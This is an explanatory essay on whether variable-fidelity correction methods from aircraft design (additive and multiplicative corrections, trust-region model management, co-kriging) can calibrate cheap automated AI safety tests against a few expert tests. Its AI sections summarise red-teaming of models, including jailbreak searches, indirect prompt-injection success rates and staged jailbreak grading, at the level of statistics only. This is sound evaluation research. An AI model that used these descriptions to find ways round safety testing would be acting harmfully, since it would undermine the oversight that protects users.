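# Correcting cheap automated AI safety tests with a few expert tests: what variable-fidelity methods from aircraft design can and cannot do

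## What counts as a cheap test and an expensive test, in aircraft design and in AI safety?

Variable-fidelity methods, also called multi-fidelity methods, estimate a quantity by combining many cheap measurements that are somewhat inaccurate with a few expensive ones that are close to correct. Engineers developed them mainly for computer simulation. *Review of multi-fidelity models* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2016) covers 157 papers, most of them from fluid and solid mechanics, which engineers use to design an aircraft's shape and structure.

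A designer comparing a thousand wing shapes cannot run an accurate simulation of each, but can run a crude simulation (the cheap test) on all of them and an accurate one (the expensive test) on a dozen, then use the accurate results to adjust the crude results for the rest. Each of the dozen wings has a paired measurement, meaning a cheap result and an expensive result for the same case. The difference between them is the discrepancy. A correction is an estimate of that difference, or of the ratio between the results, which the designer applies to the crude results for the other wings.

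Companies that build AI systems face a similar problem. Before they release a system, they want to know how often it will behave unsafely, and how badly. A program can send the system thousands of prompts while a second AI model marks the replies. A specialist in virology or computer security gets through far fewer, but can recognise a dangerous reply that the second model would mark as safe. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave unsafely in order to find its weaknesses. Whether aircraft designers' method of correcting many cheap tests with a few expensive ones also works for AI safety depends first on whether "cheap" and "expensive" mean the same thing in both fields.

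### The aerodynamic ladder

Fidelity is how closely a test or simulation matches the quantity that matters. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one that estimates the output as accurately as the current task requires. A low-fidelity model estimates the same output less accurately, usually with less computation. The same equations may therefore be high-fidelity for a first sketch of a wing but low-fidelity a year later, when the design work requires more accuracy.

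For the flow of air around an aircraft, the usual rungs run as follows, from cheap to expensive:

1. Potential flow leaves out viscosity (the internal friction of air) and any rotation in the flow.
2. The Euler equations allow rotation but still leave out viscosity.
3. The Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes equations include viscosity but leave out the individual eddies of turbulence, replacing them with a model of their average effect.
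4. A wind tunnel has real air and real turbulence, but it usually leaves out full size and open sky, since a scale model sits on a support between walls.
5. A flight test leaves out only the conditions that nobody flew.

Peherstorfer and colleagues describe the three sets of equations as a hierarchy that aerodynamic designers often use, and they place two more detailed simulations of turbulence above it. Fernández-Godino and colleagues rank experiments highest. They also say the order is sometimes unclear. For example, a one-dimensional model on a fine grid and a three-dimensional model on a coarse grid are each better in one respect. They found savings in computing time of up to 90%, but the savings depended heavily on the problem, and many papers gave too little information to calculate them.

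Aircraft tests at different levels of fidelity are convenient to compare because they take the same inputs and produce the same kinds of output. An engineer can specify one wing, speed and angle, get a drag figure from each of two tests, and subtract one figure from the other.

### A ladder for AI safety tests

AI safety has no agreed ladder, but current tests sort roughly into six rungs.

The cheapest AI safety tests use fixed prompts and an automated judge, a model that reads an AI system's output and classifies it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the Astra model in September, includes such a test. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and the score is the share that Astra refused. Because the prompts are fixed, the test doesn't measure how well Astra resists an attacker who adapts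 to its responses.

Automated multi-turn testers do react to the model's answers. OpenAI also ran attack programs that probe Astra, take in its answers and change approach over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated users instead of attackers, who held long conversations about mental health and self-harm that developed according to the model's replies. These automated tests still miss anything that only a person would think of trying.

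Paid generalists come next. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts human red-teamers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organiser. Gig workers on platforms such as Prolific are paid per task and often start with little expertise. Outsourced contractors are paid by the hour or by the task and typically follow structured guidelines. Volunteers are unpaid. A generalist can notice that a reply sounds dangerous, but often cannot tell whether what it describes would work.

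Domain experts can, at least in their own field, and they also test in more depth. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, compares two fifty-hour plans, one with fifty testers working one hour each and the other with five experts working ten hours each. The fifty testers cover more types of failure, the five experts produce harder tests that can distinguish one robust model from another, and neither plan is better overall.

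An expert's opinion still doesn't show what a person could have done without the model. Controlled trials with human participants, which laboratories call uplift trials, compare what people can do with and without it. In a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on that model's system card. Such trials don't reproduce real motives or real consequences.

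The top rung is observed use, meaning monitoring, user reports and experiments on live traffic. It leaves out misuse that nobody has attempted yet and anything the monitoring doesn't detect.

Published figures for what safety tests cost are patchy and tend to give effort rather than money. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That covers running the model under test but not the attacking programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an expert exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. That comes to 80 biologist-hours for five plans, not counting the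 time of the specialists or the independent graders.

Automated tests are cheap per case but can be very expensive in total. It is also not certain that they always have lower fidelity than expert tests. OpenAI's automated red-teaming had privileged access to Astra's private reasoning and to the internal safeguard policies. The outside organisations that tested the same safeguards brought human judgement but had less inside information, working through a testing interface that showed which stage had blocked a request. These tests are hard to rank for much the same reason as the fine one-dimensional grid and the coarse three-dimensional one, since each is better in a different respect.

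### Grader, tester and setting

An AI test can be cheap because of who grades the output, who chooses the inputs, or how artificial the setting is. Each of these savings introduces its own errors, but people who speak of "automated testing" often don't distinguish between them.

The grader is the easiest part to isolate. Anthropic intends to drop one automated biology test because its scoring rules may reject some valid answers and pass others that would not work in practice. An expert could regrade the same outputs, and each would then provide a paired measurement in which only the grading differs.

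Changing the tester can change which inputs are tried. When OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) against Astra and its safeguards, it found no material regressions. It found further jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques, and then added mitigations for them. Regrading the old replies would not have revealed these jailbreaks. Pairing cheap and expensive results is also awkward in this case, since a cheap test has no result for an input it did not include.

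Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. But the campaign's targets were simulated people, and the test appeared saturated, with scores bunched near the top. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive. A more realistic setting does not always need more people. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model. But it warns that internal and external use differ, and treats the result as a signal about internal risk more than a direct measure of safety in external use.

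| What differs | Cheap version | Expensive version | Nearest engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Automated judge | Expert reading the same output | A rough gauge and a calibrated one on the same wind-tunnel run |
| Tester | Fixed prompts or an attack program | People who choose their own inputs | The choice of which wings and flight conditions to test |
| Setting | Simulated users, tools or targets | Real people and the deployed system | Euler equations against Reynolds-averaged ones, or tunnel against flight |

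The comparison in the middle row is weak. Peherstorfer and colleagues define the cheap model and the expensive model as functions on the same set of inputs, so an engineer can pick a wing and evaluate it with either one. In red-teaming, finding the input is a large part of the expert's job, so that search is part of the test.

A laboratory that moves from fixed prompts and an automated judge to a panel of experts changes both the tester and the grader, and perhaps the setting too. If the experts find three times as many failures, the laboratory cannot tell which change was responsible, or whether the factor of three would hold for a different set of prompts. Having experts grade a sample of the automated test's outputs would at least show how much of the difference comes from changing the grader.

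### Bias, variance and estimand

Bias is error that does not shrink as more cases are run. Suppose that 2% of a model's replies are unsafe, and that an automated judge flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies. The judge will flag about 6.7% of all replies as unsafe, because safe replies are so common that the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. Judging a million more replies would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not move it toward the true 2%.

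Variance is the scatter that comes from having few or inconsistent measurements. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Another found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. With a panel that small, replacing one person could change the average a lot.

These two errors are the reason for combining tests. Automated tests have low variance but an unknown bias. Expert tests, one hopes, have less bias, but they have high variance because there are so few of them. A correction is meant to use the expert results to reduce the bias of the automated tests without adding too much variance.

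The estimand is the exact quantity that a tester wants to know, and choosing the wrong one is a separate error from bias and variance. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get a first failure. The chance of at least one failure in 392 attempts, a number that Stanford AIMS Lab uses as an illustration, is about 98%. The usual headline measure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of attempts or the share of target behaviours that produced an unsafe output, so the same model can score 1% when testers count attempts and about 98% when they count behaviours and try each one 392 times.

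The Astra card reports two tests of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party plants in material an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of them. On 1,810 curated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5%. Fifteen independent attempts at the internal test's failure rate would give about 3%, so the different way of counting explains part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from different attacks or from differences in the version tested. A correction based on the raw difference between the two published figures would mistake the effect of counting differently for a discrepancy between the tests.

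### How laboratories combine the rungs in 2026

For Astra, OpenAI supplemented its automated tests with tests by several outside groups. The nonprofit SecureBio checked the biological safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The security laboratory Irregular tested the model's hacking ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked at whether the model's reasoning is easy to monitor. Four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks using both human expertise and automated methods.

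OpenAI graded the severity of cyber jailbreaks in stages. It first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden behaviour, then screened it on a small part of a hacking benchmark, and finally ran the full benchmark. Peherstorfer and colleagues call this filtering, where a cheap model's results determine when the expensive one is worth running. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

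Filtering saves money, but it does not turn a cheap score into an estimate of real behaviour. OpenAI built its main benchmark of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The scores can show that Astra does better than its predecessor on hard cases, but not how often Astra fails ordinary users.

Anthropic uses automated evaluations, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments. It may skip the most laborious of these for models that do not advance the frontier, because it expects the results would be unlikely to change its view. For Mythos 5.1, the automated and human evidence differed somewhat. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, and none placed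 it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model may well offer serious help with known weapons but cannot replace the rare talent needed for new ones. It based the second conclusion on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

This is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but it relies on judgment, with no rule for how far a biologist's score of 2 should shift an automated score of 0.87. An outside commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complains that the evaluations for the most serious thresholds have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because models keep saturating the formal ones. That seems harsh on the experts, who followed a written rubric, but fair about how their scores are combined with the automated ones. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*,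 a workshop proposal by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), lists "calibration methods that align automated efforts with human expertise" among the opportunities for the field, and aircraft designers have had methods of that kind since the late 1980s.

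## How do engineers correct a cheap simulation with a few expensive runs?

The simplest correction is a single number. Suppose an engineer runs the cheap and the expensive simulation on one wing, and the expensive one gives 20 units more drag. With an additive correction, the engineer adds 20 to the cheap result for every other wing. With a multiplicative correction, the engineer uses the ratio of the two results, so if the expensive drag is 1.2 times the cheap drag, the other cheap results are multiplied by 1.2. More elaborate methods let the 20 or the 1.2 vary from one design to another, or combine the two corrections.

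### Adding, multiplying and combining

If x stands for a design (its angle, its thickness and so on), the general forms that Fernández-Godino and colleagues give are:

- additive: expensive(x) ≈ cheap(x) + δ(x)
- multiplicative: expensive(x) ≈ ρ(x) × cheap(x)
- combined: expensive(x) ≈ ρ(x) × cheap(x) + δ(x)

In the additive form, δ estimates the discrepancy, and in the multiplicative form, ρ estimates the ratio. In the combined form, δ estimates the error that remains after scaling by ρ. Most papers in the review that use the combined form keep ρ constant and let only δ vary with the design.

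An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. An engineer has cheap simulation results for three wings but an expensive result only for wing A, which gives a drag of 120 counts. One count is a change of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, the usual dimensionless measure of drag.

| Wing | Cheap result | Add 20 | Multiply by 1.2 | Multiply by 1.12, then add 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
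| B | 200 | 220 | 240 | 232 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 64 |

The additive and multiplicative corrections agree at wing A because the engineer fitted both of them there. At wing B they differ by 20 counts, which is as large as the error at wing A that prompted the correction. The engineer can't tell from wing A which is closer, and needs a second expensive run, on wing B. If that run gives 232 counts, then multiplying the cheap result by 1.12 and adding 8 fits both wings, and predicts 64 counts for wing C.

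Eldred, Giunta and Collis (2004), in *Second-Order Corrections for Surrogate-Based Optimization with Model Hierarchies*, combine the corrections differently, by taking a weighted average of the additive and multiplicative estimates. They choose the weight so that the average also matches the expensive result at a design tested earlier. For the three wings, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimates are the same as in the last column.

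In tests by Eldred and colleagues, the additive correction did better when the cheap and expensive functions had a similar form, and the multiplicative one did somewhat better when the expensive function was of a higher order than the cheap one. For engineers who know little about either function, they found additive corrections more consistent and less prone to large errors. Multiplicative corrections also cannot change a cheap result of zero, so an automated safety test that finds no failures would still show none after correction.

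### Letting the correction vary

With more paired measurements, an engineer can fit a curve or surface to the discrepancy instead of treating it as constant. Fernández-Godino and colleagues work through a case with 200 cheap runs, 20 of which are paired with expensive runs. The engineer can fit one surface to the 200 cheap results and another to the 20 discrepancies, then add the surfaces together. Alternatively, the engineer can use the fitted discrepancy to estimate expensive results for the 180 unpaired runs, then fit a single surface to all 200 points, giving extra weight to the 20 real expensive results. In a larger 1998 study of wing weight with 29 design variables, Balabanov and colleagues chose 2,107 designs for the cheap analysis and 101 of those for the expensive one.

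Twenty expensive runs can be enough, even though they would be far too few to map the drag on their own, because the discrepancy is often simpler than the drag. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), a review, makes this point about cheap simulations in general. Eldred and colleagues also observe that the relationship between two simulations can be closer to a straight line than either simulation is. The cheap simulation captures most of the bumps and bends in the drag, so the expensive runs only have to determine the smoother discrepancy that remains.

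That only works if the cheap simulation's results rise and fall where the expensive one's do. According to the 2025 review, success depends on a strong correlation between the two levels of fidelity, and a correction may not be enough if the cheap simulation leaves out a whole mode of behaviour. In that case, the review suggests adding a simulation of intermediate fidelity or using a more flexible model of the discrepancy. Shocks and other sudden jumps cause similar problems.

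Engineers can check a fitted correction by leaving out a measured point, predicting it from the others, and measuring the error. Fernández-Godino and colleagues report that Park and colleagues tried this check on eleven variants of six multi-fidelity methods. It helped to avoid the worst variant but did not reliably identify the best.

Some recent work replaces the fitted surface with a neural network and predicts the whole flow around the aircraft as well as summary figures such as drag. In *Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026), the cheap simulation solves the Euler equations on a coarse mesh of about 112,000 cells. For each point of the expensive simulation's mesh, the method interpolates pressure, velocity and temperature from the three nearest cells of this coarse mesh. The network uses these values to predict what the more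 detailed Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes equations would give at that point.

### Correcting the inputs

A cheap simulation can also give roughly the right results for the wrong conditions. Suppose the cheap simulation of a wing at an angle of 3 degrees gives almost the same pressures as the expensive simulation at 4 degrees. The engineer could then correct the angle instead of the pressures, using the cheap result for 3 degrees to predict the pressures at 4 degrees.

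Bandler, Biernacki and colleagues introduced space mapping in 1994 for designing microwave circuits. They used a coarse electromagnetic model for fast exploration and a fine one for a few necessary simulations. *Space Mapping for PDE Constrained Shape Optimization* (2022) defines the mapping as a function that takes an input to the fine model and returns the coarse-model input whose response is closest to the fine model's response.

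To use the mapping for design, the engineer first finds the best angle in the cheap simulation, say 2.5 degrees. The mapping shifts this by one degree, so the engineer does an expensive run at 3.5 degrees, then looks for the cheap-model angle that best reproduces the result, a step called parameter extraction. If that angle is 2.5 degrees, the search is over. If it is 2.8, the engineer updates the mapping and tries again. *Space mapping-based optimization with the macroscopic limit of interacting particle systems* (2021) points out that this procedure doesn't need the expensive model's gradient, which describes how the output changes with small changes to the input. The 2022 paper cautions that space mapping cannot be expected to work properly without a decent cheap model.

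The two models can even have different numbers of inputs. Red-teaming often wouldn't meet a stricter requirement, because human testers and attack programs seldom try the same things. But the engineer still has to recognise which cheap case corresponds to which expensive case, and it is hard to say what "closest response" would mean for a prompt and an expert's ten-hour session.

### Adapting, fusing and filtering

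Besides a correction formula, engineers need a way to choose which simulation to run next and on which design. Peherstorfer and colleagues call this problem model management and sort the solutions into three strategies: adaptation, fusion and filtering.

Adaptation means updating the cheap model with expensive results during the work. The corrections above become adaptive if the engineer recalculates them after each new expensive run. This suits the search for the best design, because the search keeps moving into regions where the old correction may no longer be accurate.

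Fusion means running both models and combining their outputs. Suppose an engineer wants a wing's average drag over all the conditions it will meet, but can make only ten expensive runs. Those runs average 130 drag counts. The cheap simulation averages 110 on the same ten conditions but 104 on a thousand, so the ten conditions probably produce about 6 counts more drag than average. Subtracting 6 from 130 gives a better estimate, 124. The cheap result serves here as a control variate, a correlated quantity used to reduce the random error in an average. Another kind of fusion is co-kriging, which uses a statistical model whose output includes its uncertainty.

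Filtering uses cheap results to decide which cases get an expensive run, as OpenAI did with jailbreaks. One of the more careful versions comes from statistical inference, where the task is to find which inputs could have produced an observed result. A program proposes a candidate, tests it against the cheap model, and runs the expensive model only if the candidate passes. Most candidates typically fail, so the savings can be large. The acceptance rule at the expensive stage also accounts for how the cheap stage chose its candidates. A simple pass mark doesn't make this adjustment, and a case that the cheap test wrongly rejects never gets an expensive run.

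Peherstorfer and colleagues confine their survey to computer models. They note that expert opinions, experiments and historical data are also sources of information, and that many of the methods could potentially extend to them. This is only encouraging for expert judgement of AI systems, because they don't test the extension.

### First-order model management, step by step

Engineers were using cheap models to speed up design in the 1970s, but for a long time they relied on rules of thumb, with unpredictable results. Eldred and colleagues recount that many methods did well on some problems but on others never reached a best design for the original, expensive model. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1997) set out a procedure that was mathematically guaranteed to reach one.

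A constant correction cannot change which design looks best. If the low-fidelity simulation predicts the lowest drag at 5 degrees, the minimum stays there after the engineer adds 20 to every drag value or multiplies every value by 1.2. To change the direction of the search, the correction has to correct the slope as well as the value.

For wing A, the cheap simulation gives 100 counts of drag and the expensive one 120. If tilting the wing up makes the cheap drag fall by 10 counts per degree and the expensive drag rise by 6, the additive correction should start at 20 and grow by 16 counts per degree. The ratio should start at 1.2 and grow by 0.18 per degree. These rates make both corrected estimates match the expensive simulation's slope at the starting angle. If the cheap simulation gives 91 counts one degree further on, the additive estimate is 91 + 36 = 127 and the multiplicative one is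 91 × 1.38, or about 126. Both estimates show drag rising, while the cheap simulation alone shows it falling. Three degrees from the start, where the cheap result is 79, the estimates differ more, at 147 and 137.

Because the correction gets less reliable with distance, the method uses it only within a trust region, a limited range of designs around the current one. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run both simulations at the current design to get the drag and its gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each design variable. Set the correction so that the corrected cheap model has the same drag and the same gradient as the expensive one.
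2. Search for the design with the lowest corrected drag inside the trust region, using only cheap runs.
3. Run the expensive simulation once on the design that the search proposes. Move there if the drag really is lower, and otherwise stay put.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement, and use the result to resize the trust region before the next round.

Eldred and colleagues double the size of the search region when the actual improvement is between 75% and 125% of the predicted improvement. They halve it when the actual improvement is 25% or less of the prediction, and they also reject the new design if it is no better than the old one. Otherwise, they leave the size unchanged. For example, if the corrected model predicts an improvement of 10 counts and the expensive run shows 8, the next search can range twice as far. If the expensive run shows only 2, the engineer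 keeps the small gain but searches half as far next time.

The guarantee depends on the matching in step 1. At the current design, the corrected model and the expensive model slope downhill in the same direction, so a short enough step downhill on the corrected model must also lower the drag computed by the expensive one. If a long step fails, the region shrinks until the steps are short enough. The proof requires the functions and their slopes to be continuous and bounded, but it requires very little else of the cheap model, because a first-order correction can make any two such functions agree in value and slope at one point. If the cheap model is very poor, the engineer needs a new expensive run at every small step, which at worst amounts to an ordinary optimisation.

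### NASA's airfoil test

In *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (2000), Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues tested the method on what they considered a potential worst case. The airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) had two parts, a main element and a flap, and flew at three-quarters of the speed of sound. The task was to reduce drag by changing the overall angle and moving the flap up or down. They used only these two variables so that they could plot the whole problem.

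The high-fidelity simulation solved the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes equations and took about 21 minutes per analysis. The low-fidelity one solved the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, on a coarser mesh and took about 23 seconds. Viscosity matters a great deal for this airfoil, and without it, changes that lowered the drag in one simulation tended to raise it in the other.

For comparison, they also solved the problem with a standard commercial optimiser that used only the expensive simulation.

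| | Expensive simulation only | With the corrected cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive drag calculations | 14 | 3 |
| Expensive gradient calculations | 13 | 3 |
| Cheap drag calculations | 0 | 19 |
| Cheap gradient calculations | 0 | 9 |
| Total time | about 12 hours | about 2.4 hours |

The drag coefficient fell about 13%, from 0.0171 to 0.0148. At the quoted speeds, the 28 low-fidelity calculations together would have taken about 20 minutes.

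Alexandrov and colleagues write that they were surprised at first, because the simulations resembled each other so little. They then plotted the cheap simulation's drag over the whole range of designs, using the multiplicative correction calculated at the starting point. The correction had reversed the trend. Although it used the expensive simulation's drag and slope at only one design, it sent the optimiser to the right corner of the plot. The optimiser found the solution in one more round.

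The cheap simulation's error therefore had to change gradually enough that measuring it at one design helped correct the simulation at designs some distance away. The simulation did not have to be accurate, or even get the direction of a trend right. Each time the search moved to a new design, the method tested that design with an expensive run and based the next correction on the result. This limited the expensive runs to designs along the optimiser's path.

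This result may not generalise, because the problem had only two variables. Alexandrov and colleagues had already tried the method on problems with more than ten variables, but they wanted much larger tests to check that the savings did not depend on the size of the problem. In earlier tests, where both models solved the same equations but one used a coarser mesh, the method saved a factor of about three. Curiously, the less similar models in the two-variable test did better, which suggests that resemblance between two models is a poor guide to how well one will correct the other.

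The test also relied on gradients, which are fairly easy to get in fluid simulation. NASA's code calculated them with an adjoint method, which gives the slopes for all the design variables at once. Each high-fidelity gradient took between 21 and 42 minutes, one to two times as long as calculating the drag. An AI laboratory has no equivalent for expert red-teaming, because an expert can say that a reply is dangerous but not how much the danger would change with each of a thousand slight changes to the prompt.

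Some versions of the method work without gradients. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe one that interpolates the cheap model's error between several expensive results and can still be proved to converge. It uses extra expensive runs in place of gradients, and it still needs some measure of which designs are near each other.

### Convergence is not accuracy

The proof shows that the search will approach a design that small changes cannot improve, as judged by the expensive simulation. A very different design may still be better. The expensive simulation is also only an approximation of a real aircraft, which Peherstorfer and colleagues say almost all existing multi-fidelity methods ignore.

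The proof also doesn't put any useful limit on how long the search will take. Eldred and colleagues showed this with Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem whose lowest point lies in a long curved valley. Their cheap model was a slightly shifted copy of the function. When they corrected it only by adding a constant, the search ended at the copy's lowest point instead of the true one. Matching value and slope led to the right point, but took 195 expensive evaluations with the additive correction and 12,955 with the multiplicative one. When they also matched the curvature, the additive correction needed only 11.

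They then replaced the cheap model with one that returned 100 for every input. Matching value and slope now took 12,891 expensive evaluations, slightly fewer than the multiplicative correction had needed with a cheap model that closely resembled the real function. The multiplicative correction had apparently gained nothing from that resemblance. The problem is artificial, and methods that use only slopes are known to do badly on it, but the result suggests that a poor choice of correction can cancel the benefit of a good cheap test.

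Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues (2025), in *BISTRO*, cite several studies in which trust-region methods with a misleading cheap model did worse than the expensive model alone. They add that the cheap model tends to lose its value near the end of the search, because its best design usually differs from the expensive model's. Their algorithm therefore starts with a trust-region search on the corrected cheap model, then switches to a search that follows the expensive model's slopes and uses cheap runs only to reduce random error. On problems that included a space shuttle re-entry with 20 design variables, it cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 29.

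Even when the search goes well, the corrected model is accurate only near the designs the search visited. After the airfoil test, NASA had drag figures from expensive runs for three designs, and no particular reason to trust the corrected drag for designs far from those. This hardly matters to a designer, because nobody is going to build those airfoils. But a laboratory that wants to know how often its model behaves unsafely needs the correction to hold, at least on average, over everything users might type, and a search that concentrates on one region does not provide that. The trust-region method more closely resembles a search for a model's single worst failure, while estimating a failure rate calls for fusion.

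### How much engineers save

The fivefold saving in the airfoil test means 80% less computation, which is good but short of the 90% achieved on some problems in the review by Fernández-Godino and colleagues. They sort the published results by how much computation the combined method used, as a share of what the high-fidelity model would need alone. Of the 30 entries in their table, nine used 20% or less, but eight used more than 60%.

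They did not find that optimisation studies saved the most where the cheap model was cheapest, possibly because very cheap models also tend to be less accurate. Their evidence is thin, because only 18 of 120 papers on optimisation reported both costs clearly enough to include. Published results probably also overstate the savings, since engineers have little reason to write up a correction that saved them nothing, and the figures generally leave out the time people spend setting up the method.

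The review singles out a 2016 airfoil study by Padrón and colleagues as an example of good reporting. The study used an additive correction with the same two kinds of simulation as NASA. The cheap simulation cost 7% as much per run as the expensive one and had an error of 18%. The combined method reduced the error to 5%, at 13% of the cost of using only the expensive simulation.

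## How can a corrected estimate state its own uncertainty?

In the three-wing example, multiplying the low-fidelity result by 1.12 and adding 8 predicted a drag of 64 counts for wing C, but gave no margin of error. The high-fidelity simulation might give 63 counts or 95. The engineer needs a margin to decide whether to stop or, if it is wide, do another high-fidelity run. The standard way to get one is co-kriging, a statistical model that predicts high-fidelity results from low-fidelity ones and gives an uncertainty for every prediction.

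### Gaussian processes

Co-kriging grew out of kriging, which uses only one kind of measurement. D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer, pioneered kriging in the 1950s to estimate the richness of ore across a site using a limited number of core samples. If two samples ten metres apart both contain rich ore, the rock between them probably does too, but you can infer little from them about rock a kilometre away.

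Kriging now usually relies on a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves (or surfaces, if there is more than one input). A huge range of curves is possible before the first measurement, and each measurement eliminates those that don't pass through it. The average of the remaining curves is the prediction, and their spread at any point is the uncertainty there. The spread is zero at a measured point, where all the remaining curves meet, and grows with distance from the data. The heights of the curve at any set of points follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, so a computer can calculate the average and spread directly, without generating any curves.

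How fast the spread widens depends on how strongly the model links one point to another. For a single design variable x, the formula that Forrester, Sóbester and Keane (2007), in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*, use for this link is:

correlation between x and x′ = exp(−θ × |x − x′|^p)

The correlation is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The exponent p controls how smooth the curves are, and is usually 2 if the engineer expects no sudden jumps. θ controls how quickly the correlation falls. When p is 2 and θ is 12, for example, the correlation is 0.89 for points 0.1 apart and only 0.15 for points 0.4 apart. Engineers rarely know θ in advance, so a program looks for the value that makes the measured results most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. With several design variables, each gets its own θ, so a small change in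 angle can lower the correlation more than a small change in thickness.

### The Kennedy-O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, extended this approach to simulations of different quality, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. For one cheap and one expensive simulation, their model is:

expensive(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x)

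This is the combined correction with a constant ρ, but cheap(x) and δ(x) are now both Gaussian processes, so each has an uncertainty as well as a value. The engineer knows the cheap result exactly for designs already run and only approximately for the rest. The model treats δ(x) as independent of the cheap process, so a high drag value from cheap(x) does not help predict whether the remaining error is high or low.

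The model also assumes that once an engineer has run the cheap simulation on one wing, running it on other wings won't help predict the drag the expensive simulation would give for the first. Statisticians call this a Markov property. It fails if the cheap simulation gives the right results for the wrong conditions, as when its pressures at 3 degrees matched the expensive simulation's at 4. In that case, the cheap run at 3 degrees predicts the expensive result at 4 better than the cheap run at 4 does.

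To estimate ρ and δ, the engineer subtracts ρ times the low-fidelity result from the high-fidelity result for the same design, so engineers usually run the high-fidelity simulation on designs that already have a low-fidelity result. Forrester and colleagues first spread the low-fidelity runs evenly over the range of designs, then pick a subset for the high-fidelity simulation whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. Kriging can fill in a missing low-fidelity result, so paired measurements are not strictly necessary, but the filled-in value has its own error. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) presents a newer method that doesn't require the high-fidelity points to be among the low-fidelity ones.

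The uncertainty comes from the low-fidelity process and the discrepancy. Both parts are zero at a design with a high-fidelity run, and only the discrepancy part remains at a design with just a low-fidelity run. Low-fidelity runs can therefore reduce the uncertainty a great deal if the discrepancy is easy to predict, but hardly at all if it isn't.

### A worked example

Forrester and colleagues demonstrate the method on a made-up function of one variable, x, which runs from 0 to 1:

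expensive(x) = (6x − 2)² × sin(12x − 4)

With the constants they chose, the cheap version works out as half the expensive value plus 10x. It is a poor stand-in. The expensive function has its lowest value, about −6, near x = 0.76, while the cheap function is lowest near x = 0.09, at the other end of the range. They sampled the cheap function at 11 evenly spaced points but the expensive one at only four. The values at those four points, rounded, are:

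| x | Cheap | Expensive | Expensive − cheap | Expensive − 2 × cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 | −3.9 | −8 |
| 0.6 | 5.9 | −0.1 | −6.1 | −12 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 15.8 | −2.1 | −20 |

At x = 0.8, the true value is −4.9, but kriging with only the four expensive values predicts roughly 8 when θ is about 12, its maximum-likelihood value. The standard error (the model's estimate of its typical error) is a little over 3, so a band of two standard errors on each side runs from about 2 to 15, far too narrow to include the true value. The fitted curve misses the deep dip between 0.6 and 1 because none of the four points falls in it.

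With the cheap data added, the plain differences in the fourth column fall and then rise again. The differences in the last column are mostly larger, but they lie on the straight line −20x, so four points are more than enough to predict the rest. At x = 0.8 the line gives −16. The cheap result there is 5.5, or 11.1 when doubled before rounding, and adding −16 gives the correct value of −4.9.

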